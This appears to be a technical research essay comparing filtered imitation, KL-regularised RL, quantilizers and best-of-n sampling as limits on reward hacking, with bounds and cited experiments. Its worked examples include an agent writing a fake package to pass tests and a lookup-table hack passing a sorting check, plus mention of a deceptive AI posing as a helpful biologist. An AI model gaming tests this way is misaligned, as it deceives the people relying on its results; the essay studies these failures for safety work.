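These replies work best when the reward can't be trusted. If the reward is perfect, the critic seems right that the best answer is better than a random good one, apart from the value of knowing the model's uncertainty. But if the reward is flawed, the highest-scoring output may exploit the flaw, and keeping some of the prior's variety limits how often the model produces that output.

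Other commenters thought the penalty might only help optimisation, by keeping the model trying different things and slowing its changes enough for people to update the reward model as its outputs shift. One expected any method that controlled how far the model moved to work about as well, at least while developers were changing their models only a little. For example, developers could limit each update instead of using the penalty.

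Practice gives this objection some support. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when below, by at most 2% per step. This is odd if β represents the strength of evidence, which shouldn't depend on how far the learner has already moved. The lecture also shows a GRPO run with β set to zero. Over about a million attempts the reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing such settings, and that it doesn't explain why the reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

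The developers' reason for adding the penalty matters little for the safety comparison, though, because the ideal result is a reweighted prior as long as the penalty is in the objective.

A third group of comments concerned models that act over several steps, for example by searching the web or talking to a person. The record of such a task includes replies that the model didn't write. One answer in the thread was that the model still has a distribution over actions in each situation, and that settling on the best action may be what developers want in such tasks. The disagreement is then about whether they want a decision-maker or a model of text. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on the general theory, adds that an entropy-regularised form of RL is equivalent to exact inference only when the environment responds predictably. When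 chance plays a part, it corresponds to variational inference, which is approximate.

Chance in the environment also breaks the 1/a bound. Suppose an agent has to install a software package and pass some tests. The download server works 99% of the time, and when it works, the agent always passes honestly. When the server is down, the agent normally reports the problem and fails the tests, but once in 1,000 times it writes a fake package that passes. The acceptance rate is about 99%, so the bound seems to allow the rate of faking to rise by only about 1% of its original value. But every accepted record with the server down contains a fake package. A model that imitated the accepted records perfectly would write a fake whenever the server was down, and its overall rate of faking would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

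The bound still holds for the accepted records, including the server's replies. It fails for the new model because fine-tuning changes what the agent does but not how often the server breaks. The ideal KL-regularised model with a β of 0.3 would do better, faking in about 3% of the cases where the server was down. In practice, only about one accepted record in 100,000 would contain the fake, so a network might not learn much from it. Even so, for agents that interact with the world, premise 3 needs a separate bound for each situation the agent can reach.

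### Where the analogy with Bayes breaks down

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evidence is something that happened. A pass-or-fail filter is close to this because each accepted answer did pass the filter. However, in the example with three kinds of answer, 18% of the accepted samples were failures.

With a numerical reward, there is often no event to condition on. Levine introduces an imaginary event, that an action is "optimal", and defines its probability as the exponential of the reward. He acknowledges that this may at first seem arbitrary. Doubling every reward squares these probabilities and makes the posterior much more concentrated, without any new evidence. Rewards can also be poor evidence of what people want. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which human raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

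Fine-tuning also only approximates the filtered distribution. The formula for q describes an unlimited number of accepted samples, while a real training set may contain two or three per prompt. Even if a model writes the lookup table only once in 1,000 tries, it makes up half the training data for a prompt when it appears among eight samples with just one honest solution. Such accidents should average out over many prompts. The formula also does not cover prompts on which nobody ran the filter, where the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

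The network may also be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. About 35% of his starting model's sequences are valid. He then trains a simpler model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one, so it has to generate the last symbol without using the first.

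Imitation and KL-regularised RL have the same ideal result, but this simple model falls short of it differently under each. When the model imitates the filtered distribution as closely as it can, its samples stay varied, but only 39% are valid, which is barely an improvement. RL with a weak penalty raises validity to nearly 100%, but the model almost stops producing most of the valid sequences. At a β of 0.2, three sequences that repeat one symbol (000, 111 and 222) have 97% of the probability, and at 0.1 the sequence 000 has 97% on its own. The filtered distribution gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences that the RL model almost never produces. RL also collapsed under a weak penalty when Dymetman used a model that could represent the target.

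The example is tiny, and a large network can represent far more than a model with one symbol of memory. But it shows that premise 5 can be partly right in practice even where the ideal results are the same.

Researchers can check how closely a real training run resembles conditioning by comparing the mix of passing answers before and after training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that with a pass-or-fail reward, an ideal RL update makes passing more common but leaves the distribution among passing answers unchanged. Exact filtering does the same. If the sorting function and the lookup table were equally common before training and the lookup table is three times as common as the sorting function afterwards, the training has done something other than condition the model on passing. A loss of overall variety is less informative and is not a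 warning sign in itself, because conditioning can cause it too. The median model loses two thirds of its entropy, a measure of variety, just by dropping its six failing answers.

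## Quantilizers and the effect of larger sample counts

Developers can make a filter stricter by drawing more samples and keeping a smaller share of them. The accepted answers then score higher, but the 1/a bound gets weaker because a is smaller. Jessica Taylor studied this trade-off in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", which predates modern language models. She wanted an agent that could pursue a badly specified goal without doing anything extreme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

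### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer uses a proxy reward to rank actions from a trusted distribution p, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. It keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities under p add up to a fraction q, then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. (Here q is a number between 0 and 1, not the filtered distribution q(y) of the previous section.) With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of p by probability. With q = 1, it imitates p, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that p could produce.

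Let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action y. For actions inside the top fraction this is p(y)/q, and for actions outside it is zero. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than p(y)/q. So for every action

Q(y) ≤ p(y)/q

Now let c(y) be the cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Nobody has to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all actions gives

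Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(y) · c(y)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution p. For a 0.1-quantilizer the limit is 10 times the expected cost of p, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is 100 times. A quantilizer reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction it samples from.

The first inequality is the 1/a bound for a filter with acceptance rate q. Taylor also proved that no method with the same guarantee gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer. Suppose a strategy S has an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of p for every cost function. Then S can't give any action y a probability above p(y)/q, because otherwise the bound would fail for the cost function that is 1 for y and 0 for every other action. S gets the most proxy reward under this cap by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the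 next best, until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

### When the guarantee is useful

The theorem limits a q-quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times that of p, so it helps only if p's expected cost is small. This is hard to check when the cost comes from rare disasters. If people inspect 1,000 outputs from a model and find nothing terrible, the true rate of terrible outputs could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). A 0.01-quantilizer built on that model could then produce a terrible output 30% of the time. For a pretrained language model, whose outputs reflect all kinds of text on the internet, the safety argument depends much more on its first premise, that the model's ordinary behaviour is acceptably safe, as q shrinks.

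Good and bad effects can also cancel out in the trusted distribution. Suppose half of the actions people take have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000, and the other half have an unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half and cause a harm of 1,000 every time. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts only the harms. The expected harm under the trusted distribution was already 500, and the quantilizer doubled it.

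Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which method gives the best guarantee under different limits on the proxy reward's error. If the proxy can overestimate an action's true value by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount, quantilizing is best. If only overestimates are limited, either full optimisation or plain imitation has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. The online essay *when to use quantilization* discusses the same results and concludes that a fully general, autonomous agent falls into this last case, because its actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

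Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. Carey ranked recorded human games by the proxy and trained networks to copy only the top ones, which amounts to one round of filtered imitation on human data. The reinforcement-learning agents got high proxy rewards but low true scores in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them on true score. However, most of the benefit seems to have come from copying people. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. It did slightly worse in the other two, including video pinball, the only game that met the theorem's conditions.

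### Whole plans and separate steps

The factor 1/q applies to each selection the quantilizer makes. If it selects a complete plan, that plan can become at most 1/q times as likely. If it selects each of T steps separately, a particular sequence of steps can become (1/q)^T times as likely.

Suppose an agent makes 30 choices between two options, the trusted distribution takes each option half the time, and exactly one sequence of choices causes a disaster. The trusted distribution would produce that sequence about once in a billion attempts. A 0.5-quantilizer that selects whole sequences would at most double that probability. But one that selects each choice separately always takes the option with the higher proxy reward, so if those options make up the disastrous sequence, it causes the disaster every time.

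This matters less when each choice does separate harm and the harms add up, because the expected total is still at most 1/q times as large. The bigger factor applies to harms that depend on a combination of choices, such as a program that is dangerous only when all its lines are in place. For language models, a filter applied to complete answers keeps the single factor of 1/q, but a search procedure that scores and selects every few tokens doesn't.

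### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling behaves much like a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return an output y only if y is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n · p(y). Multiplying this bound by the cost of y and summing over all outputs, as before, shows that the expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times the expected cost of sampling from p. The same limit holds for any rule that returns one of the n samples, because the argument doesn't depend on how the system chooses among them.

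Best-of-n is less reliable than a quantilizer at reaching the top 1/n of outputs. All n samples fall below that level with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for large n, so best-of-n reaches it only about 63% of the time. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer's choice is at the 95th percentile, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

The KL divergence follows from the same percentiles. If u is the rank of an output, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, ordinary samples are spread evenly over u. The highest of n samples has density n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the outputs best-of-n returns gives

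KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u for the highest of n samples is −1/n. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has a divergence of ln n, so for large n best-of-n stays almost one nat closer to the original model.

The formula assumes that no two samples tie and that no single output is common. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The selected distribution can't move more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original however large n is, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula also overestimates the distance for pass-or-fail scores, because most samples tie. In the median task, where a quarter of answers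 pass, best-of-16 with ties broken at random is about 1.32 nats from the original model, while the formula gives 1.84. For long answers with fine-grained scores, the formula is usually close, because the same text rarely appears twice.

Suppose the original model causes a catastrophe once in a million outputs, and the proxy reward ranks catastrophes above everything else.

| Samples n | KL divergence without ties | Bound on the chance of catastrophe | Actual chance in this worst case |
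|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 0.0016% | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 100% | 63% |

At a million samples, the bound no longer limits the chance of catastrophe. The KL divergence is a poor indicator of this risk because it only roughly doubles between the last two rows, while the chance of catastrophe rises more than six hundredfold.

### Do quantilizers add any safety?

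In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers the obvious way to build a quantilizer today, which is to prompt a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish some task, sample many answers, and return the best. With one sample, the system is about as safe as the people it imitates and no more useful, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

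Drawing more samples makes a quantilizer more useful, but Jermyn argues that it also makes it more dangerous, because brilliant and catastrophic answers are both improbable under the original model and heavier selection makes both more likely. The quantilizer might imitate a biologist having the best insight of their life, a biologist too capable to exist today, whose inventions have consequences nobody foresees, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a helpful biologist. Jermyn therefore sees little advantage in a quantilizer over the generative model it is built on. He also objects that it uses computation inefficiently, because selection strength grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. A thousand samples provide about ten bits of selection, and he suspects that developers would do better to use the computation for a larger model.

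One commenter replied that Jermyn should have compared the quantilizer with an agent that maximises the proxy reward without restriction, not with the quantilizer's own base distribution. Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to such an agent, and nobody expects them to be safer than their base. The commenter accepted that they help only if the base is safe and the task doesn't need very strong selection, and thought an unsafe base was a bigger problem than the selection itself. The commenter also suggested reducing the compute needed at run time by training a student model on the filtered outputs, which is filtered imitation.

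The reply seems right about what quantilizers are for, but Jermyn's point still limits what they can do. Drawing more samples increases both power and danger, so whether a task is feasible depends on how often the base model solves it compared with how often it causes a disaster. If good solutions appear once in 100 samples and disasters once in a billion, best-of-1,000 will almost always find a good solution, and the chance of disaster is at most one in a million. If both appear once in a million, no number of samples gives both a high chance of success and a useful guarantee against disaster.

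Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the proof only needs the expected cost under p to be finite, but developers can't learn that expected cost from samples unless the cost of an action is limited. Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist.

### Imperfect rewards and large n

The worst-case bounds don't show what usually happens when n grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with best-of-n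 or with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard policy-gradient method, and tracked the gold reward.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

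Here R is the gain in gold reward, α describes how much true improvement each unit of distance brings at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both α and β differ between the two methods. By these formulas, the gold reward under best-of-n falls back to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it does so at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

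Larger proxy models and more training labels both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most about

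σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of labelled comparisons, and p (here just a number) the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ ln(pM), further optimisation uses up distance without any reliable improvement. Since the divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The reward grows far more slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

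The test used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold reward from best-of-n grew as the theory predicts, though for the smallest proxy model a logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of a logarithm.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

At equal KL divergence from the starting model, best-of-n is on average no gentler than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n both improved the gold reward and over-optimised at much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. They attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n selects only among outputs of the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the model left by the previous step, and some of those changes are unrelated to the reward.

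For this reason they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they compared them at equal proxy reward, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but it eventually reached a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although they suspect this depended on their settings.

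Some of the difference probably comes from the training process rather than from the objective of reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the ideal result of KL-regularised RL, which they approximated by exponentially reweighting the same 8,192 answers. The peak gold reward followed the same law under both, and the fits were almost equally good. They did no training, so the comparison does not show how an actual RL run might go wrong.

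At equal KL divergence, best-of-n's advantage over RL is a guaranteed limit on how often it produces rare outputs. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats and can cause the one-in-a-million catastrophe at most 0.1% of the time. A model trained another way could have the same divergence and cause it 48% of the time, because KL divergence doesn't limit each output's probability separately. The experiments on average gold reward would hardly ever detect such an event, so a developer who sees only the two systems' average scores would miss this advantage.

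### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In their theory, Aouad and colleagues assume that rewards follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the effect of heavy-tailed errors in the reward, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

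Suppose that errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of an error larger than t. Errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million outputs. A model that raises their frequency to one in 1,000 gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. For errors above a million, a frequency of one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. As the errors become more extreme, the model can keep this gain while its divergence shrinks towards zero. If the errors are light-tailed, with the chance falling as e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of close to 10 nats, however extreme the errors are.

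Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if errors are heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, but no more true value than it has. A KL penalty therefore can't guarantee a good outcome. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best model's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

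The effect of filtering also depends on whether the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, if the errors are heavy-tailed, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to that of unfiltered ones, because almost everything above a very high threshold got there through a large error. If the errors are light-tailed, the true value keeps rising. Filtering alone therefore doesn't protect against a bad enough reward. Limiting the number of samples still does, because the most extreme errors are unlikely to be among them.

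Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that it would wrongly score highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models appear to be light-tailed, but that is only indirect evidence about their errors. The reassuring theorems also assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

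A limit on the reward prevents this kind of failure, and pass-or-fail tests have such a limit. But the limit doesn't help against hacks that pass the tests, such as the lookup table in the median task.

### Softer and more cautious selection

If too many samples are harmful, developers can try to choose the best number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under common assumptions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as the number of samples grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to look for a higher one. However, the paper's tuning method needs some true scores as well as proxy scores, and developers lack true scores for the tasks that worry them most.

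Another option is to choose less greedily among the samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n outputs and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward. This approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ shrinks and the original model as λ grows. For a fixed λ, the result approaches the ideal KL-regularised model with β = λ as n grows, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the median task, where a β of about 0.30 was enough for a 90% pass rate, a hundred samples would bring the result within 0.07 nats of the ideal. Much smaller values of λ would require an enormous number of samples.

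Soft best-of-n with a limited n can even be safer than the exponential weighting it approximates. In the earlier example of one adversarial sentence among a million ordinary ones, exponential weighting needed a huge β to avoid it. Soft best-of-n with 100 samples returns the adversarial sentence at most about once in 10,000 times, whatever λ is, because that sentence usually isn't among the samples.

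Other researchers change the penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a reward model whose errors are small on the base model's typical answers. They show that this isn't enough. Any method can fall short of the best comparable model by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where ε² is the average squared error and C measures how strongly the better model favours answers that are rare under the base model. With an error of 0.0001, which looks excellent, and C = 10,000, the shortfall can be a quarter of the whole scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. Best-of-n does well for a carefully chosen n, but Huang and colleagues prove that it gets worse once n is too large.

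Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities rather than its logarithm, so it rises much more when a rare output becomes common. Of the two models with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, best-of-1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 500, while the model that causes the catastrophe 48% of the time has one of about 230,000. With this penalty, extra samples beyond a certain point do no harm, however large n gets.

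In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that approach too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including the good ones. They instead penalize individual answers, using a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from the language model. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared error from the answer's reward.

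They trained this network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best sample count and at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BBH-Hard, best n | BBH-Hard, n = 512 |
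|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, which suggests that this reward model was unreliable outside simple mathematics. When the reward is that unreliable, staying close to typical behaviour works better than selecting by reward.

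The results come from one small language model and mainly one reward model, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other models. The method also targets hacks that look strange, so it would probably miss ordinary-looking ones such as the lookup table.

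## How one filtered-imitation update compares with one policy-gradient update

According to premise 5, reinforcement learning lacks the limits that filtered imitation has. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a comparable limit, but many developers now train without the penalty, so for those runs we have to compare the updates. The two updates point in the same direction if the current model wrote the answers and each one either passes or fails, but in different directions when the answers come from an older model.

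### Fresh samples give the same gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the current model writes the answer y, and let R(y) be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model's pass rate is

A(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y)

A policy-gradient step changes the network in the direction that raises A fastest, written ∇A. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇ln π(y),

∇A = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇ln π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so developers can estimate it by sampling. A failed answer contributes zero, and a passing answer contributes ∇ln π(y), the direction that makes that answer more likely. Imitation moves the network in the same direction because its loss on a passing answer is −ln π(y).

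Shenfeld and colleagues prove this identity and show that the two gradients differ only by a factor equal to the pass rate. In the median task, two of the eight sampled answers pass. The policy gradient divides the sum over those two answers by eight, while imitation divides it by two, so the imitation step is four times as long. A smaller learning rate can undo this difference.

Imitation also lowers the probability of failing answers, even though it never trains on them. Suppose the network has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The policy gradient for each score is π(y) · (R(y) − A). If the eight median functions are equally likely, the gradient is +0.094 for each passing answer and −0.031 for each failing one. Imitating the filtered distribution gives +0.375 and −0.125, again four times as much.

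With many prompts, the factor matters more because it changes which prompts affect the update most. The table shows the weight each method gives ∇A at different pass rates, assuming large samples.

| Method | 1% pass rate | 25% pass rate | 99% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitation, pooling all passing answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitation, same number of passing answers per prompt | 100 | 4 | 1.01 |
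| GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |

Keeping one answer per prompt therefore puts far more weight than GRPO does on hard problems, where a hack may be the only answer that passes.

### Baselines and negative examples

GRPO subtracts the mean reward as a baseline. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the average of ∇ln π(y) over the model's own answers is zero, but it does change individual updates. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning as policy-gradient training with a baseline fixed at zero, so every accepted answer gets the same weight no matter how good the model has become. If all eight answers pass, imitation, unlike GRPO, still makes those eight more likely and equally good answers that weren't sampled less likely.

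Negative weights are riskier when the answers are old. Lowering an answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the training objective by 4.6 times the answer's weight, and each further hundredfold reduction improves it by the same amount, without limit. Fresh sampling limits this because the model soon stops writing the answer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing negative examples gives the objective an upper limit and keeps the model closer to the distribution that produced the samples. Removing them also limits how much the model can improve before developers have to sample again.

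### Imitating an older model's answers

Suppose an older model p wrote the answers, with acceptance rate a, and q is the filtered distribution. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating the accepted answers raises a lower bound on the new model's pass rate. They start by rewriting the pass rate as an average over the old answers:

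A(π) = Σ p(y) · (π(y)/p(y)) · R(y)

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π(y)/p(y) gives

A(π) ≥ Σ p(y) · R(y) · [1 + ln π(y) − ln p(y)]

Since p(y) · R(y) = a · q(y), this is the same as

A(π) ≥ a · [1 + Σ q(y) · ln(π(y)/p(y))]

Only the term with ln π(y) depends on the new model, and its average over q is what imitation maximises.

At the start, π equals p, the bound equals the true pass rate, and the two gradients match. As the model changes, the bound loosens because ln u grows more slowly than u. In the median task, if the passing answers keep their proportions, the bound is 42% when the true pass rate is 50%, 57% when it is 90%, and 60% when it is 100%. For a task that the old model passes 1% of the time, the bound never rises above 5.6%.

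The true policy gradient weights each old answer by π(y)/p(y), its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. An answer that has become four times as likely therefore counts four times as much. Imitation keeps this weight at one, so it stops at the filtered distribution, while the policy gradient can move past it.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. Pulling the left lever succeeds half the time, and pulling the right one always succeeds. A model that picks at random produces twice as many successes with the right lever as with the left. A model that imitates those successes picks the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds in five sixths of its attempts. RL would learn to pick the right lever every time.

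Qin and Springenberg treat this as a failure of imitation, but it can also make imitation safer. If the left lever is an honest solution that unreliable tests reject half the time, and the right lever is a hack that always passes, imitation leads to the hack two thirds of the time and RL leads to it every time. The imitator falls short of the maximum reward for the same reason that it stays within the 1/a bound.

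The proposed remedy restores the missing weights, within limits. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way on 1,000 curated solutions scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the lever example, restoring the weights in full made the model pick the right lever every time.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that a related change, dynamic fine-tuning, can make training unstable. This version of imitation is closer to RL and weights each demonstrated answer by its current probability. The weighting tightens the bound, but the model concentrates on answers that were already likely and drifts away from the base model. With 10,000 medical training questions, dynamic fine-tuning lowered the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model by 2.2 points. When a KL penalty, which developers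 often associate with RL, was added, the score rose by 10.7 points instead.

Training on a different model's answers can produce much larger updates. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that copying a fixed answer y amounts to policy-gradient training with a reward of 1/π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y. An answer that the model would write once in 1,000 tries gets an effective reward of 1,000. The effect cancels for the model's own fresh answers, because the model produces such an answer only that rarely.

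### How much each method forgets

We can't tell from the algebra how a large network's behavior changes on prompts outside the training set. Shenfeld and colleagues measured one such change, forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning a new task.

The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the imitation runs used correct answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

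The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning new tasks and retaining old abilities. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere. Imitation reached similar performance only by forgetting, most severely in mathematics. When the researchers repeated the chemistry imitation runs on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, high scores on the new task still came with substantial forgetting.

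A smaller experiment tested what predicts forgetting. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and its later accuracy on clothing measured how much it forgot.

Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, whichever method produced the change. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

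This divergence is KL(old ‖ new), the reverse of the order used in the bounds on filtering. It is large when the new model has nearly stopped producing outputs that the old one often produced, so it is better for measuring forgetting than for finding rare outputs that have become common. The benchmarks don't test whether a model looks for new ways to reach a goal, so low forgetting is only weak evidence about goal-directedness.

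### Fresh answers or negative examples?

In these experiments, RL differed from imitation in that it used fresh answers from the model itself and learned from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences using four methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Source of answers | Uses failures? | KL divergence at equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Small |
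| Imitating correct answers only | Current model | No | Small |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Outside source | No | Larger |
| SimPO, which compares good and bad answers | Outside sources | Yes | Larger |

The second method, filtered imitation with new samples at every step, behaved much like GRPO. The source of the answers mattered more than whether the method used failures, as we would expect from the gradient identity. The result counts against premise 5, because unpenalised RL drifted no further than imitation of the same kind of data. But the experiment used one task and one small model, and it measured only average drift.

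### The convergence theorem and the oracle data

Shenfeld and colleagues offer an explanation for why RL should stay close to its starting point without a penalty. They describe policy-gradient training as two repeated steps. The first replaces the current model with the closest distribution that always passes, which is the filtered distribution. The second fits the network to that distribution. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the always-passing model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, among those the network can represent.

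The proof requires the possible models to form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities depend linearly on the adjustable parameters apart from a normalising term. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy this. The proof also requires every model to give every output some probability and at least one model to always pass. These two conditions conflict if taken literally, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit that training approaches.

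The theorem also requires a nearly complete fit in each cycle, which makes the procedure closer to repeated filtered imitation than to ordinary RL. A policy-gradient run takes only one small step towards the filtered distribution before sampling again, so it can end at a different policy.

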